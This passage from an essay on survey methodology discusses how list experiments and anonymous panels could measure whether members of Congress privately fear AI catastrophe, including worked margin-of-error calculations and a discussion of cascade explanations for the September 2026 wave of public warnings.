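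The existing survey answers allow a better comparison. About 46 respondents had experience in the Department of Defense, and a researcher with access to the data could compare the estimates of those still serving with the estimates of those who had left. If serving staff were as worried in confidence as former staff, the public difference between the two groups would probably come from what serving staff are free to say, though this conclusion would rest on a small group.

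### Washington's sudden chorus

The calls for urgent action that followed Coxon's warning in September 2026 fit Kuran's theory well. Congress had shown little interest the week before he posted it, but afterward many members seemed worried. On this reading, many had long been uneasy, and each new statement made it safer for others to speak.

A common cause could also have led members to speak at the same time, even if none had been hiding a belief. They read the same news, received calls from constituents and faced the same election, so they could all have spoken without noticing what the others were doing. Members who had given the subject no thought in August had no private belief to hide.

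The timing of members' statements could help distinguish a cascade from a common reaction. In a cascade, members with the safest seats or strongest views should speak first, while those with more to lose wait for others to go first. If members are instead reacting to the same news, those who heard it at the same time should speak at about the same time, whatever their circumstances. Dated posts on X would allow a rough test, although a member in a competitive seat might also post late because staff wanted more time to check the wording.

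The lawmakers who spoke up were mostly Democrats, and two weeks later Raw Story was still finding Republicans who were openly scornful of the warning. Their scorn is some evidence against the view that nearly all of Congress was secretly frightened, since a large cascade should have made it safe for hidden believers in both parties to speak. The threshold model could explain this if Republicans respond mainly to other Republicans, too few of whom had spoken. The simpler explanation is that many Republicans did not believe the warning.

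### Asking without exposing anyone

List experiments let researchers study sensitive opinions without asking any respondent to state one. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The control group sees a list of harmless statements, and the other group sees the same list plus the sensitive statement. Respondents in both groups report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones.

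A version for members of Congress might use these statements:

- My office has too few staff for its workload.
- Congress should meet for more weeks each year.
- I enjoy campaigning more than legislating.
- Members should be allowed to vote remotely.

The second group would also see "There is at least a 10% chance that AI will kill more than 10 million people by 2050." Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their totals should come from the added statement. The estimated share who agree with it is

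*p̂* = *T̄* − *C̄*

where *T̄* is the average number of statements that people with the longer list agree with, and *C̄* is the average in the control group. If the averages are 2.4 and 2.1, the estimate is 30%.

The design assumes that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people answer the others, and that people count it honestly. A member who agrees with all five statements, or with none, reveals their view of the sensitive one, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would accept or reject together.

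The price of secrecy is a very imprecise estimate, because differences of opinion about staffing and remote voting add noise to the totals. If *s* is the standard deviation of the answers in each group, and the groups have *n*₁ and *n*₂ members, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*s*²/*n*₁ + *s*²/*n*₂)

With 50 legislators in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 39 percentage points, so the estimate of 30% would be compatible with any true share from 0% to 69%. Even if all 535 voting members of Congress took part, the margin would still be about 17 points. Each member would have answered only one version of the list, and the researcher would have to estimate their response to the other version from the other group.

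| Design | Respondents | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct yes-or-no question | 100 | about 10 points |
| List experiment | 100 | about 39 points |
| List experiment | 535 | about 17 points |
| List experiment | 1,537 | about 10 points |

A list experiment therefore needs about 15 times as many people to match the precision of a direct question. The 1,537 people in the last row are more than the combined membership of the House of Commons and House of Lords. American state legislatures have enough members, but about 21% would have to reply, and the survey by Jacobson and colleagues got just under 2%. Researchers can improve precision by giving everyone two lists and putting the sensitive statement on the first list for half of the respondents and on the second for the rest. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, averaging them cuts the 39 points to about 28.

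To detect falsification, researchers would also ask a direct question and compare the results. If the list experiment estimated that 30% of members expected a catastrophe but only 15% said so when asked directly, some were probably hiding their belief. If 45% said so when asked directly, some were probably claiming a belief they did not hold. With 100 respondents, though, chance could easily produce either gap.

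Research on other subjects suggests that the gap between public statements and private belief may be small. In 2020, Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that dishonest answers typically shifted results by less than 10 percentage points. Most of those experiments involved ordinary citizens. Virginia Oliveros used the method to study political work for patrons among about 1,200 municipal employees in Argentina, a far larger sample than surveys of legislators usually achieve.

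Anonymity may not be enough to make politicians answer surveys honestly. Katharina Janezic and Aina Gallego surveyed 816 Spanish mayors and asked them to toss a coin, which nobody else could see, to find out whether they would receive a detailed report of the results. So many mayors reported the winning side that a substantial share must have lied, and members of the two main parties lied more than others. As in a list experiment, the researchers could estimate dishonesty in the group without identifying who had lied. Some mayors lied for a very small reward, so a legislator who wanted a survey to show that Congress was worried or calm about AI catastrophe might well lie on an anonymous questionnaire.

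### Asking the same people again

An anonymous panel protects respondents less than a list experiment does, but it gives more precise results. Its organisers ask the same people a direct question several times and store the answers under codes, so they can follow each person without publishing names. Punchbowl News already runs a panel of senior congressional staff, though its published questions have not covered AI catastrophe.

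Suppose 100 legislators say in August, and again in late September, whether they consider a catastrophe a serious possibility. Fifteen change from "no" to "yes" and three from "yes" to "no", so belief has risen by 12 points, with a margin of error of about 8. Two separate list experiments of 100 people each would measure the same change with a margin of about 55 points, which is far too wide to detect it.

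A panel can also measure changes in belief when respondents are somewhat dishonest. If believers understate their fear by the same amount each time, both results will be too low, but the change between them will be about right. The change will be less reliable if the pressure on respondents shifts between the two dates, as it did in September. Strict anonymity would reduce this problem, because a member gains little from voters or party leaders by giving a fashionable answer that nobody can trace.

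Some panel members drop out, and being asked about human extinction every month may make the rest think about it more than their colleagues do. Legislators on a small panel may also doubt that a code hides who they are.

An anonymous survey of the same members before and after 8 September could have distinguished between the explanations for that month's increase in public warnings far better than any count of speeches. If their answers had barely changed, the increase would have mainly reflected what members felt able or obliged to say. If the anonymous answers had also shown more concern, many members would probably have changed their minds. No pollster appears to have asked the question both before and after that date.
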